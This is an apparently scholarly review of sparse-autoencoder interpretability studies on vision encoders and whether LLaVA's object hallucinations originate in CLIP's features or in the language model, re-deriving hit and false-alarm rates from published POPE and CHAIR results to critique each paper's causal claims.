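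On scenes with a label for every pixel, the best single features for each class in a TopK dictionary reached 57.5% of a linear probe's F1. Changing the loss to encourage neighbouring patches to share features, with a separate group of features for local detail, raised this to 65.4%. It also worsened the reconstruction, most of all in fine spatial detail, where the ordinary dictionary's advantage in variance explained grew from 0.11 to 0.37. The change may help less with a fork on a crowded table, which covers only a few patches, than with a wall or a lawn.

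### Trained and random dictionaries

Good examples of a feature would be weak evidence about the encoder if a dictionary of random directions produced equally convincing features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found something close to this in language models. They trained dictionaries but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

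Another test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four dictionary types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If vision dictionaries behave similarly, a rare or small object is less likely to get its own feature than a common one such as a person.

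The near-random dictionaries were still partly learned. Training could move each feature's direction until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to the start. The encoder also learned when to activate each feature.

The evidence from vision is more favourable to trained dictionaries. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether features of DINOv2 correspond to categories in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing every class that activates it, then computed the share of that category's classes that activate the feature. This share exceeded 0.99 for 479 of 491,520 trained features but only 6 of the same number of random directions. A feature active on a single class scores 1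 automatically, but 90 features in one late layer covered every class of a broader category, such as whales or warships.

These numbers show that training finds real structure, but 479 is only about 0.1% of the features. The test also can't distinguish a feature that tracks warships from one that tracks the sea, because ImageNet gives each picture one label and pictures of warships usually include water. Olson and colleagues have some evidence that the features capture more than texture. A classifier trained on them recognised 63.4% of pencil sketches, against 62.2% for one trained on the raw DINOv2 vectors. But on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, it scored 66.3%, against 75.2% for the raw vectors. The classifier uses many features together, so neither result shows that any single feature tracks its object.

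### Another training run, another feature

Dictionaries trained on the same vectors with different random seeds contain different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the effects of ablating a feature carry over from one dictionary to another. Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings, using layers of DINOv2 and of SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on images and text. Li matched 128 features from each dictionary one to one with features in each of the others, based on how similar their directions were. Li then ablated the two features in each pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

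| Setting | Features per dictionary | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions, or when Li shuffled the counterparts. This is good evidence that trained features are more than artefacts, and it goes further than comparing top images because it measures what the features do. But in two of the three settings, most ablations had a noticeably different effect with another seed. Feature splitting explains little of this, since replacing the single counterpart with a weighted combination of all the features in the other dictionary raised the number of passing pairs by only 3% to 13%. Li trained on 4,000 images, so larger training sets might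 give more stable features.

Li also tried to name the features using COCO's object outlines. A feature got a name if one category covered at least half of its total activation across the patches, on two separate sets of images. In the three settings, only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 features qualified. For the median feature, the best category covered 8% to 10% of the activation. The unnamed features may still have a clear meaning, since COCO doesn't outline textures or parts of objects, but very few of them track a COCO object.

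The few features that had names had stable ones. When both features in a pair had a name, the names agreed in 230 of 231 cases. They agreed even in 29 of the 30 named pairs that failed the ablation test, although these pairs involve only a small number of features. Two dictionaries can therefore each contain a feature that deserves the name "fork", yet ablating one of these features can change the encoder's output differently from ablating the other. Researchers who ablate a fork feature from a single dictionary need to repeat the test with other seeds before attributing the result to the encoder.

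## Whether the vision encoder already contains the mistake

A feature can reveal a mistake in the encoder only if the encoder makes one. If the patch vectors clearly distinguish a table with a fork from one without, but the model still reports a fork that isn't there, the mistake must arise after the encoder.

Studies that don't use sparse dictionaries disagree about whether the mistake starts in the encoder. Jing and colleagues attribute much of object hallucination to the encoder, as do Xu and colleagues. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the language model instead. In *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, Oh and Hwang (2025) argue that the way researchers measure CLIP makes it look worse than it is.

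### Asking CLIP directly

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so the cosine similarity between the vectors from its image and text encoders works as a score for how well a text fits a picture. LLaVA keeps only CLIP's image encoder.

Jing and colleagues used this score to test CLIP without the rest of LLaVA. They put object names into the sentence "There is a/an {object} in the image" and compared the result with the picture. Each picture came with one object that was present and one that was absent, so guessing would score 50%. They also gave LLaVA's language model a written list of the objects in each picture, in place of the picture itself. These are the accuracies on POPE:

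| Tested system | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 83.33% | 87.30% | 86.00% |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.42% | 86.63% | 85.13% |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.33% | 88.33% | 84.33% |
| LLaVA-7B's language model, object list | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.67% |
| LLaVA-13B's language model, object list | 99.67% | 99.67% | 99.33% |

The paper emphasizes the random subset, where CLIP scores 83.33% and the larger LLaVA scores 91.33%. It concludes that CLIP itself hallucinates and that LLaVA's later training partly corrects this.

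Later training can't restore information the encoder has lost, because the projector and the language model receive the image only as CLIP's patch vectors. If LLaVA recognises an object that CLIP's score gets wrong, the patch vectors probably contain information that the score doesn't use. The score depends on the whole-image vector, in which a small object such as a fork may be barely represented, whereas LLaVA receives the patch vectors.

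LLaVA may instead have guessed well from the context. Many absent objects in the random subset are unlikely in the scene, such as a giraffe at a dinner table, so a language prior helps the model to answer "no". In the adversarial subset the absent objects suit the scene, and the same prior lowers accuracy. The table fits this account, since both LLaVAs beat CLIP on the random subset and fall slightly below it on the adversarial one. But this is weak evidence, because CLIP does worst on the random subset, which should be the easiest, and the paper doesn't explain why. The figures for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA also probably come from only 300 questions.

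### Replacing the picture with a list

Jing and colleagues' strongest evidence is that LLaVA's language model scores almost perfectly when given correct object lists, hardly ever reporting an absent object. They infer that the main cause of hallucination lies before the language model, in the encoder or the projector.

This inference goes too far, because the list makes the task much easier. With a complete list, the model only has to check whether the word "fork" appears. The patch vectors of a crowded table may leave a lot of doubt about whether there is a fork, and a language prior could then decide the answer. The test shows that the language model answers correctly when the evidence is clear, but not what it does when the evidence is weak.

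Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic, imperfect list in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*. They kept the image and added an object detector's output to LLaVA's prompt. F1 rose from 89.0% to 95.4% on the random subset. On the adversarial subset it rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, still far below the scores with a perfect list. Better visual evidence therefore helps, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the encoder lacked that evidence or the language model failed to use it.

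Jing and colleagues also tested the projector by training linear probes to classify pictures from the vectors before and after it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.97% to 70.83%, and the losses on two simpler datasets were smaller. The projector thus keeps most of the information that identifies the main subject of a picture. These datasets give each picture only one label, so they don't cover harder cases such as a fork at the edge of a table.

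### Damaging or replacing the encoder

Xu and colleagues intervened on the visual side of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the average accuracy on the three POPE subsets:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Random noise added to the picture | 73.9% |
| Picture reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

Accuracy rises and falls with the quality of the visual input, which the paper treats as causal evidence that visual features drive hallucination. It is causal evidence about accuracy, but accuracy combines false alarms with misses. Before any change, this LLaVA's hit rate was about 91%. If the noise lowered the hit rate to about 70% and left the false-alarm rate unchanged, accuracy would fall to the 73.9% in the table. This is plausible, since noise and low resolution hide small objects. The paper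 counts misses as hallucination, so the result supports its claim under that definition, but it may not be evidence about why the model reports objects that aren't in the image.

The encoder swaps must also have required training a new projector, because LLaVA's accepts only vectors of 1,024 numbers, while the smaller CLIP produces vectors of 768 and SigLIP-SO400M vectors of 1,152. The language model may have been retrained too, but the paper doesn't describe this step. The swaps changed accuracy by only about two points in either direction, and differences in training could account for part of that.

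Jing and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by improving CLIP without changing its size. They used GPT-4 to add false objects to correct captions or remove true ones, trained CLIP to reject the altered captions, and then trained LLaVA with the improved encoder. In a second version, they left CLIP unchanged and gave LLaVA extra training in describing marked regions of images. The false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracies and F1 scores on the adversarial subset.

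| Version of LLaVA-7B | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.13% | 7.1% |
| Improved CLIP | 85.87% | 6.5% |
| Original CLIP, extra region training | 85.53% | 6.8% |

Both gains are small, and the improved encoder's is only slightly larger. On a second set of questions, with pictures from the NoCaps collection, the two versions did equally well. Both lowered the adversarial false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 23%, assuming the questions are balanced as in POPE. Training the rest of the model to use an unchanged encoder therefore helped about as much as improving the encoder. This suggests that the original CLIP already contained some of the information that LLaVA needed.

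### Similarity, attention and altered pictures

Xu and colleagues also asked LLaVA ten yes/no questions about each COCO picture and counted the picture as a case of hallucination if LLaVA got any of them wrong. They then took 500 pictures with errors and 500 without, and measured the cosine similarity between LLaVA's vector for each picture and its vector for the correct caption. The average similarity was 0.158 for pictures without errors and −0.122 for pictures with errors.

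The gap is large, but it's hard to connect to any particular false object. The caption describes what the picture contains, so its similarity to the picture doesn't measure whether the encoder registered a fork that isn't there. The grouping is also coarse. If LLaVA answered each question correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, 72% of pictures would have at least one wrong answer, and many of these would have a single miss and no false alarm. Crowded pictures probably produce more errors and are also harder to sum up in a caption, which could create the gap even if the encoder misperceived nothing.

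The gap also doesn't point clearly to the encoder. LLaVA has no text encoder like CLIP's, and the authors describe both vectors only as embeddings from the multimodal model, so the picture's vector has probably already passed through the projector. Jing and colleagues measured similarity after the projector and found an average of only 0.03 between COCO pictures and their captions. When they gave the projector a separate round of training to raise this similarity, accuracy on the random subset improved from 87.42% to 88.56%. Low similarity may accompany hallucination, but on the adversarial subset the same training lowered accuracy to 84.57% and made the model report absent objects more often, raising the false-alarm rate from 7.1% to about 11%.

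Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced LLaVA's answers showed a similar correlation. When the object was absent, the maps for wrong answers had 6.2% lower entropy than those for right answers, meaning the influence was concentrated in fewer places. In one example, the most influential region contained something that looked like the absent object. We would expect this if the encoder represented a napkin as a fork. However, Xu and colleagues computed the maps by tracing the answer back through the whole model, so a region may stand out because the language model treated it as a fork.

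They also altered pictures slightly, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, until LLaVA's answer flipped. In 500 successful cases, the projected patch vectors changed by an average of 5.7% and the language model's vectors for the text by 2.6%. They conclude that the visual vectors lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. The result shows that a small change on the visual side can produce a false report. But the search for each alteration used the whole model's answer, so the weakness could be in any part of the model. Wherever it is, an altered picture can affect the answer only by changing the visual vectors first.

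Fine-tuning on these altered pictures raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1%, compared with 84.9% for fine-tuning on captions containing false objects instead. The paper presents the difference as support for a visual cause. But the fine-tuning adjusted the encoder, the projector and the language model together, with a learning rate 20 times higher for the language model than for the encoder. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changes in how the language model processes the picture.

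### A bench that isn't there

Tan and colleagues studied a picture of a skateboarder that contains no bench, but which LLaVA described as having two. They trained a linear probe to estimate which objects LLaVA represents internally as present, and the probe's estimate for "bench" was high at some image patches.

These patches come before the question and the answer in LLaVA's input, and each position in the language model can draw only on earlier ones, so the words of the description can't have put the bench there. The paper suggests that the false belief "may originate from the image-perception stage".

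The encoder is only one possible source of the mistake, though. For each patch, the probe reads the vector that enters the language model and the vectors after each of the model's layers. It could have found the bench in a late layer, after the language model had associated skate parks with benches. A probe on the encoder's output alone would avoid this problem.

The probe's labels are also a problem, because they were the objects that LLaVA mentioned in its descriptions, whether or not those objects were in the picture. The probe thus learned to predict what LLaVA would say. If LLaVA often mentions benches in pictures of skate parks, a patch showing a ramp could yield a high estimate for "bench" even if the encoder had represented the ramp perfectly. The paper also shows only one picture. It doesn't report how often the probe gives a high estimate for an absent bench that LLaVA never mentions,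 and without that rate the example can't show that the signal predicts false reports.

### How much of the weakness is in the score

Oh and Hwang question whether CLIP's image-text score is a good measure of the encoder. They used OHD-Caps, a benchmark in which a model must pick the caption without hallucinated objects from several candidates. CLIP's usual score picked the right caption for only 22.6% of COCO and 12.4% of NoCaps images. The benchmark's creators had taken such results as a sign that the encoder's capacity is too limited.

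Oh and Hwang left CLIP unchanged and scored each noun in the caption separately as well. For a caption s with N nouns, the new score is

F-CLIPScore(s) = (score of s + sum of the scores of its nouns) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose a picture shows a lady and two children with a tennis racquet. The correct caption scores 0.30 and a caption that adds a car scores 0.31, so the usual score ranks the false caption higher. If "lady", "children" and "racquet" score 0.24 each and "car" scores 0.14, the new score is 0.255 for the correct caption and 0.234 for the false one.

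This change raised accuracy to 62.2% on COCO and 46.6% on NoCaps. Each image's vector was the same before and after the change, so it must have contained more information about the objects than the usual score reflected.

Part of the gain may come from a preference for captions with fewer nouns. If single nouns usually score lower than whole sentences, the new score tends to be higher for such captions. In the example, suppose a longer caption adds an object that really is in the picture, and that the caption scores 0.31 and the new noun 0.24. The longer caption's new score is 0.254, just below that of the shorter one. Oh and Hwang report that CLIP's typical mistake was to choose captions with extra objects, so this preference alone would correct some of its choices.

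The new score also falls well short of a CLIP fine-tuned on this kind of task, which reached 84.0% on COCO and 85.2% on NoCaps with the usual score. Fine-tuning changed the text encoder as well as the image encoder, so the improvement doesn't show that the original image encoder was missing something. Oh and Hwang found that the vectors of captions with hallucinated objects changed differently from those of correct captions, while the picture vectors changed by similar amounts whether or not the original CLIP had chosen correctly. Much of the improvement may therefore be in the text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use.

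This could explain a puzzling result that they cite from the benchmark's creators. Fine-tuning made CLIP better at choosing captions, but in one test, connecting the fine-tuned CLIP to a multimodal model lowered the model's POPE accuracy from 85.4% to 81.2%.

Oh and Hwang's other experiment adds little. They used the new score to remove poorly matching captions from LLaVA's early training data, which raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%. With other amounts of filtering, accuracy was between 50.1% and 51.8%, hardly better than guessing.

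### CLIP on the questions LLaVA gets wrong

Ren and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed to settle the dispute. They tested CLIP on the questions in POPE's random subset that LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly. They turned each question into "A photo of a [object]" and used the similarity between this text and the image to decide whether the object was present. CLIP was right on 83.01% of these questions, and they conclude that the encoder can detect the objects even when LLaVA hallucinates.

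But they count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misses. The figures they report for an untreated LLaVA-1.5-7B, a precision of 92.13% and a hit rate of 72.80%, imply about 408 misses and 93 false alarms in 3,000 questions. On the failed questions, CLIP had a hit rate of 98.33% and a precision of 83.71%. Together these figures give the following breakdown:

| LLaVA's error | Questions | CLIP right | CLIP wrong |
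|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 408 | 401 | 7 |
| False alarm | 93 | 15 | 78 |
| Total | 501 | 416 | 85 |

The total reproduces the reported accuracy of 83.0%, so the reconstruction is probably close to the real counts. CLIP did well because it found objects that LLaVA had missed. When LLaVA reported an object that was absent, CLIP's score also counted it as present in about 84% of cases. A system that answered "present" to all 501 questions would have scored 81%. The 83% is good evidence that LLaVA overlooks objects that CLIP detects, but it doesn't rule out the encoder as a source of false alarms.

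For their second argument, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities LLaVA gave to possible answers with and without the picture. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones, so the picture made less difference when LLaVA was wrong. A strong language prior would produce this result, but so would a vague signal from the encoder, because the language model would then have little besides the text to rely on.

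They then subtracted some of the text-only preference from LLaVA's answers. This cut the false alarms from about 93 to 39 without changing the encoder, which suggests that the patch vectors often held enough information to reject the absent object. However, the comparison overstates the method's benefit. The untreated LLaVA picked its answers by random sampling, and the subtraction also made that sampling less random, so some of the errors it removed may have been due to chance. LLaVA's F1 on this subset was 84.85% with the method, below the 87.3% that its developers reported without it.

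### Are the two 83% figures comparable?

Jing and colleagues found that CLIP was right on 83.33% of the random subset, and Ren and colleagues found that it was right on 83.01% of the questions LLaVA got wrong. If these figures measured the same thing, CLIP would be about as accurate on the questions LLaVA got wrong as on other questions. Its errors would then have little to do with LLaVA's, and encoder features could explain few hallucinations.

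The figures are not comparable because the sentences differed between the two groups, and half of the objects in the first test were absent, compared with fewer than a fifth in the second. The useful comparison for object hallucination is between the absent objects that LLaVA reported and those it correctly rejected. CLIP counted about 84% of the reported objects as present. Its rate for the rejected objects is unknown and depends on how high the similarity had to be for CLIP to answer "present". Ren and colleagues don't state this threshold in their description of the test.

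Whether CLIP's errors are linked to LLaVA's depends on how often CLIP counts absent objects as present across the whole subset. If CLIP, as Ren and colleagues used it, would score 83.33% on the whole subset with a hit rate of 98.3%, its false-alarm rate would be about 32% overall but 84% on the objects that LLaVA falsely reported. Its errors would then be heavily concentrated where LLaVA hallucinates, the opposite of what the matching figures suggest. If the threshold was instead so low that CLIP counted 84% of all absent objects as present, its accuracy on the whole subset would be about 57%, and its errors would have no connection with LLaVA's.

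Even a strong concentration of shared errors would not be conclusive. Some may be mistakes in POPE's answer key, and CLIP and LLaVA may both be responding to a laid table without mistaking anything for a fork. The encoder could be involved in as many as five-sixths of LLaVA's false alarms on this subset under the first assumption, but under the second, the test gives no reason to attribute any of them to it.

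## What changing encoder features does to hallucination

Comparing CLIP's errors with LLaVA's can't show whether one causes the other, so a better test is to edit the encoder's features and leave the rest of the model alone. Lyu and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, in the most direct study so far of encoder features and hallucination. They conclude that hallucinations arise mainly when features tied to an image's content are disrupted or activate without support in the image.

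They trained their dictionary of 65,536 features on ImageNet, with the same settings as Pach and colleagues, but ran the analyses on COCO. For each image, they listed the 20 features with the highest activations. Ten features appeared on every list. They call these features "always-on" and find that they respond to general textures and areas of colour. The other ten on each list are image-specific features, which respond to things like cats or grass. Always-on features typically have activations between 10 and 80, while most of an image's top 40 features have activations between 5 and 15.

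### Adding noise to the image

The authors first added increasing amounts of noise to the images of POPE's random subset. They measured how much each image's list of top features changed:

change ratio = 1 − (features on both lists ÷ K)

The change ratio is the share of the top features lost after adding noise, so if 12 of the top 20 remain, the ratio is 0.4. More noise led to more wrong answers and higher change ratios. The features of individual patches changed fastest, followed closely by the image-specific features of whole images, while the always-on features hardly changed.

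The authors infer that disrupting image-specific features causes hallucination. But noise damages everything the encoder extracts from an image, so many other measures of damage would also rise with the errors. The always-on features are stable partly because of how they were selected. The authors chose them because they rank in the top 20 on every image, and the change ratio only measures whether a feature stays in the top 20.

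The example is a photograph of a camera. The camera feature's activation was 10.6 at the lowest noise level, 9.4 at the middle level and 0.8 at the highest. LLaVA first described a black Konica Minolta with a large lens, then only a camera lens, and finally a colourful object that might be a piece of art. The drop in activation could explain why LLaVA stopped mentioning the camera, but it doesn't explain why LLaVA mentioned a piece of art, which is the object hallucination.

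### Setting features to zero

The ablation, which is the study's main causal evidence, set one group of features at a time to zero and reran POPE. The unedited model's scores in this test match those reported elsewhere in the paper for POPE's random subset, so the ablation almost certainly used that subset.

The paper gives only accuracy and F1, but because POPE's questions are balanced, the hit and false-alarm rates follow from these two. Call the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate f, accuracy A and the F1 score F. The share of present objects missed is 1 − H, so the two kinds of error add up to

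(1 − H) + f = 2(1 − A)

F1 compares hits with both kinds of error:

F = 2H ÷ (2H + (1 − H) + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives F = H ÷ (H + 1 − A). Solving for H gives

H = F(1 − A) ÷ (1 − F)

The false-alarm rate is then H − (2A − 1), as in the earlier formula. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports the hit rate, which lets us check the calculation. For an untreated LLaVA-1.5 with 81.38% accuracy and an F1 of 79.65%, the calculated hit rate is 72.9% and the published rate is 72.78%.

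For the image-specific features, H is 0.5736 × 0.3692 ÷ 0.4264, or 49.7%, and f is 49.7% − 26.2%, or 23.5%. The last two columns below are recalculated this way and do not appear in the paper.

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63% | 84.99% | 87.0% | 17.8% |
| Always-on | 84.68% | 85.08% | 87.4% | 18.0% |
| Image-specific | 63.08% | 57.36% | 49.7% | 23.5% |
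| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.31% | 84.65% | 86.5% | 17.9% |

The ablation mostly made LLaVA miss real objects. In a subset of 3,000 questions, it added about 560 misses and 86 false alarms. The paper nevertheless presents the drop in accuracy as confirmation that image-specific features are "the primary drivers of hallucinations".

A loss of information is enough to explain even the extra false alarms, without any misleading features. Suppose the ablation left LLaVA with no useful evidence on 62% of the questions, and it guessed "yes" on 27% of those. If its other answers stayed as accurate as before, its hit and false-alarm rates would be exactly those in the table. This match isn't evidence that LLaVA guessed, because many other results could be matched by choosing different percentages.

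The result also casts some doubt on the idea that unsupported activations cause false alarms. If they did, and if the responsible features were among the strongest on the image, setting those features to zero should have removed many of the original false alarms. But the total number of false alarms rose. The edit may have removed some old false alarms while adding a larger number of new ones, but checking this would require following the individual questions that LLaVA got wrong before the edit.

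### Were the controls adequate?

The random control may have removed almost nothing. With an average of 20 active features on each of 576 patches, at most about 11,500 of the 65,536 features can be active in a typical image. The real number is probably much lower, because neighbouring patches share features. A random draw of ten features would therefore include fewer than two active ones on average, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. The features ranked 21 to 40 on each image would have been a better control, since most of them are active at strengths of 5 to 15.

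The always-on features are a more useful control. Their activations are at least as large as those of most image-specific features, so removing them probably changed the vectors a lot, yet accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that the size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop in the image-specific row. However, a feature that is similarly active on every image carries little information about which objects are present, and the language model may have learned to ignore it.

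The two weak controls help with another problem, which is that poor reconstruction might have lowered accuracy. The paper describes decoding the edited activations into patch vectors but doesn't mention adding back the reconstruction error, and it includes no test with an unedited reconstruction. If the error wasn't added back, the random row is close to that test because it edits so little, and its accuracy is only 0.3 points below the untouched model's. Poor reconstruction therefore can't explain the loss of more than 21 points in the image-specific row, although it may have changed some individual answers.

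### A dog, a tennis ball and a fork

The best evidence that encoder features can contribute to object hallucination comes from three images. In each case, LLaVA reported an object that wasn't there, and the researchers identified an active feature that they associate with that object.

The first image shows two people walking with a partly hidden sheep. LLaVA described it correctly, but answered "yes" when asked whether there was a dog. Setting a dog feature to −10 changed the answer to "no". The second image shows a tennis player in mid-swing on a clay court, with no ball. LLaVA described a ball in the air near the racket and answered "yes" when asked whether there was one. Suppressing a tennis-ball feature changed the answer to "no". The third image shows a table with a cake, fruit, cookies and crackers, but no fork. LLaVA listed a fork among the utensils and confirmed it when asked. After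 a fork feature was suppressed, LLaVA stopped mentioning the fork and answered "no".

In a fourth case, LLaVA called a black apple red, which is an attribute error rather than an object hallucination. A feature for red strawberries was strongly active. Suppressing it, or raising two apple features, changed the answer to "black".

In all of these cases, the question and the language model's weights stayed the same, so changing one encoder feature was enough to reverse a false answer. For the apple, this was one of two edits that worked. These results go beyond the white-image experiment of Pach and colleagues, who created false objects by forcing features far above their normal strength, because here LLaVA made the false reports without any intervention.

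But reversing an answer doesn't establish what caused it. Unedited activations are never negative. If the dog feature had an activation of 3 on some patch, ablation (setting it to zero) would subtract 3 times the feature's direction, while setting it to −10 subtracts 13 times that direction. If the edit covered the whole image, it also subtracted 10 times the direction from patches where the feature was inactive. Such an edit could outweigh evidence for a dog from other sources. The feature's activity was necessary for the false answer only if setting the feature to zero would also have reversed that answer.

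An edit this strong might also hide real dogs, though the paper's other examples give some reassurance. In an image with a dog and a chair, a setting of −30 removed the chair from the description, but the dog didn't fully disappear until −100. The paper attributes this to the dictionary's many dog features for different breeds and poses. In another image, setting three dog features to −10 each was enough to remove the dog. A single feature at −10 may therefore spare a clearly visible dog but hide a small or partly covered one. Applying the same edit to pictures of real dogs, sheep and empty fields would show how selective it is.

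Chance could also have reversed some answers, because the paper's default setting samples LLaVA's words at random. If LLaVA gave "yes" a probability of 60%, it would answer "no" in about 40% of repeats without any edit. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fork, because the written description changed along with the answer. The paper presents the cases as illustrations and doesn't report how many reversals of false answers were tried, or how often the same features were active on images where LLaVA correctly rejected the object.

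The dog case also shows that the encoder alone does not explain the hallucination. CLIP processes the image without the question, so the dog feature had the same activation when LLaVA described the scene correctly as when it answered "yes". The feature may have contributed to the error, but LLaVA falsely reported a dog only when asked about one.

Attempts to insert objects suggest the same. Making LLaVA mention a dog in a simple scene with birds required setting one dog feature to 50, several times the usual activation of a strong feature. A busier scene required 500, or 20 for each of three dog features. So a single feature at its natural strength may rarely be enough to put an object into a description. It could still change the answer to a direct question, or add to evidence from other features and to a language prior.

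### Steering by contrast with a noisy copy

The authors based contrastive neuron steering on these observations. It runs the encoder twice, once on the original image and once on a noisy copy, and compares the activations. If z is the list of activations on the clean image and z′ the list on the noisy one, the steered activations are

z_new = z + λ(z − z′)

The method leaves the always-on features unchanged. The dictionary then decodes the new activations into patch vectors for the projector. Results were best with λ = 1 and 500 steps of noise. At this λ, the rule doubles the clean activation and subtracts the noisy one, so features that noise weakens become stronger, and vice versa.

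The rule never checks whether a feature corresponds to a real object. These invented activations for a table without a fork show what can happen:

| Feature | Clean | Noisy | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, present | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Small spoon, present | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Fork, absent, fades with noise | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Fork, absent, grows with noise | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The rule treats the spoon and the first fork identically. It suppresses a false fork feature only if noise strengthens it, and doubles one that disappears with noise. It also raises features for real objects, which could reduce misses and help the model reject absent objects even if no false feature is involved. Better benchmark scores would therefore not confirm that false features cause hallucinations. Confirming this would take a method that finds the false features and suppresses only those.

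The effect on a clearly visible object may be small. The rule would raise the camera's activation from 10.6 to about 11.8, taking the activation at the lowest noise level as the clean value. The activation of a faint feature that disappears with noise would double, so steering may help most with small or partly hidden objects.

### Results on POPE

Steering raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about three points on every POPE subset. The recalculated rates show that the source of the improvement differs:

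| POPE subset | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.6% → 87.8% | 87.0% → 88.8% | 17.8% → 13.3% |
| Popular | 81.3% → 84.7% | 87.0% → 90.7% | 24.3% → 21.3% |
| Adversarial | 75.9% → 79.2% | 86.9% → 91.9% | 35.2% → 33.6% |

Most of the gain on the random subset came from fewer false alarms, but about three-quarters of the gain on the adversarial subset came from more hits. Steering removed only about 24 of the roughly 528 false alarms on the adversarial subset. If steering worked by removing false features created by context, it should have helped most on that subset.

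This split is uncertain because the steered model's hit rates rise from 88.8% to 91.9% across the three subsets, although the questions about present objects are identical. The unsteered model's hit rates stay within 0.1 points of each other. In *SAVAA* (2026), which tests other steering methods on LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model in the same series, each method's hit rates on the random and popular subsets also agree to within 0.1 points. Randomly sampling the words and the noise could cause some variation, but 3 points is a lot over 1,500 questions. If the true hit rate on the adversarial subset were 88.8%, the published accuracy would imply a false-alarm rate of 30.5%, a larger improvement. If the true hit rate on the random subset were 91.9%, the false-alarm rate there would be 16.4%, and most of the improvement in false alarms would disappear.

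The authors tested four other models as well. On the adversarial subset, recalculated rates show that the same method had quite different effects:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.0% → 96.2% | 39.8% → 39.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 84.5% → 88.1% | 36.1% → 32.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 72.6% → 75.4% | 13.9% → 10.3% |
| Qwen-VL | 72.4% → 73.8% | 7.3% → 2.1% |

For the larger LLaVA-1.5, nearly all of the improvement comes from more hits. For Qwen-VL, most of it comes from fewer false alarms, which would fit the paper's account better. However, Qwen-VL's steered results on the random subset combine 88.23% accuracy with an F1 of 86.29%, and with balanced questions that F1 allows an accuracy of at most 87.9%. Either at least one figure is wrong or the questions were not balanced, so the other Qwen-VL results also need checking.

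All of these comparisons depend on the unsteered baseline. *CAST* (2026), which steers the language model's attention to the image, reports 78.96% accuracy and an F1 of 77.57% for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial subset. Those figures imply a hit rate of 72.8% and a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. The false-alarm rates of the unsteered models in the two papers differ by about 20 points, while contrastive neuron steering changed the rate by less than 2. LLaVA-1.5's developers report an adversarial F1 of 84.2% without steering, which is higher than the steered model's 81.5%.

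Random sampling may partly explain the weak baseline, and it could also exaggerate the benefit of steering. Suppose steering raises the probability that LLaVA assigns to the correct answer from 70% to 80%. With random sampling, LLaVA gives the correct answer 10 percentage points more often. If it always picked the most likely answer, it would be correct both times and the improvement would be zero. Repeating the test without sampling would show how many of LLaVA's most likely answers steering changes.

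### Results on captions

On CHAIR, steering lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 55.1% to 51.2%, and the share of mentioned objects that were false from 16.4% to 14.8%. Without the rule that exempts always-on features from steering, the figures were 52.4% and 15.3%, so the rule accounts for a little under a third of the improvement. LLaVA-NeXT started with fewer errors and improved less, with its share of captions containing a false object falling from 30.2% to 29.2%.

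The paper limits captions to 128 tokens but doesn't report their average length, which affects CHAIR scores. AMBER, another captioning benchmark, also measures how many of an image's annotated objects a description covers. On AMBER, steering LLaVA-1.5 reduced the share of false objects from 7.8% to 7.1% and the share of descriptions containing a hallucination from 36.4% to 34.7%. Coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, so hallucination fell without the descriptions leaving out more of the image. This is the study's best evidence that steering reduces object hallucination, although the changes are small and the paper reports no margins of error or repeated runs.

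Scores on several general tests also improved slightly. For example, accuracy on VizWiz, a set of visual questions from blind people, rose from 50.00% to 50.92%. These gains are consistent with a method that strengthens visual evidence in general, but they aren't specific evidence that it removes false objects.

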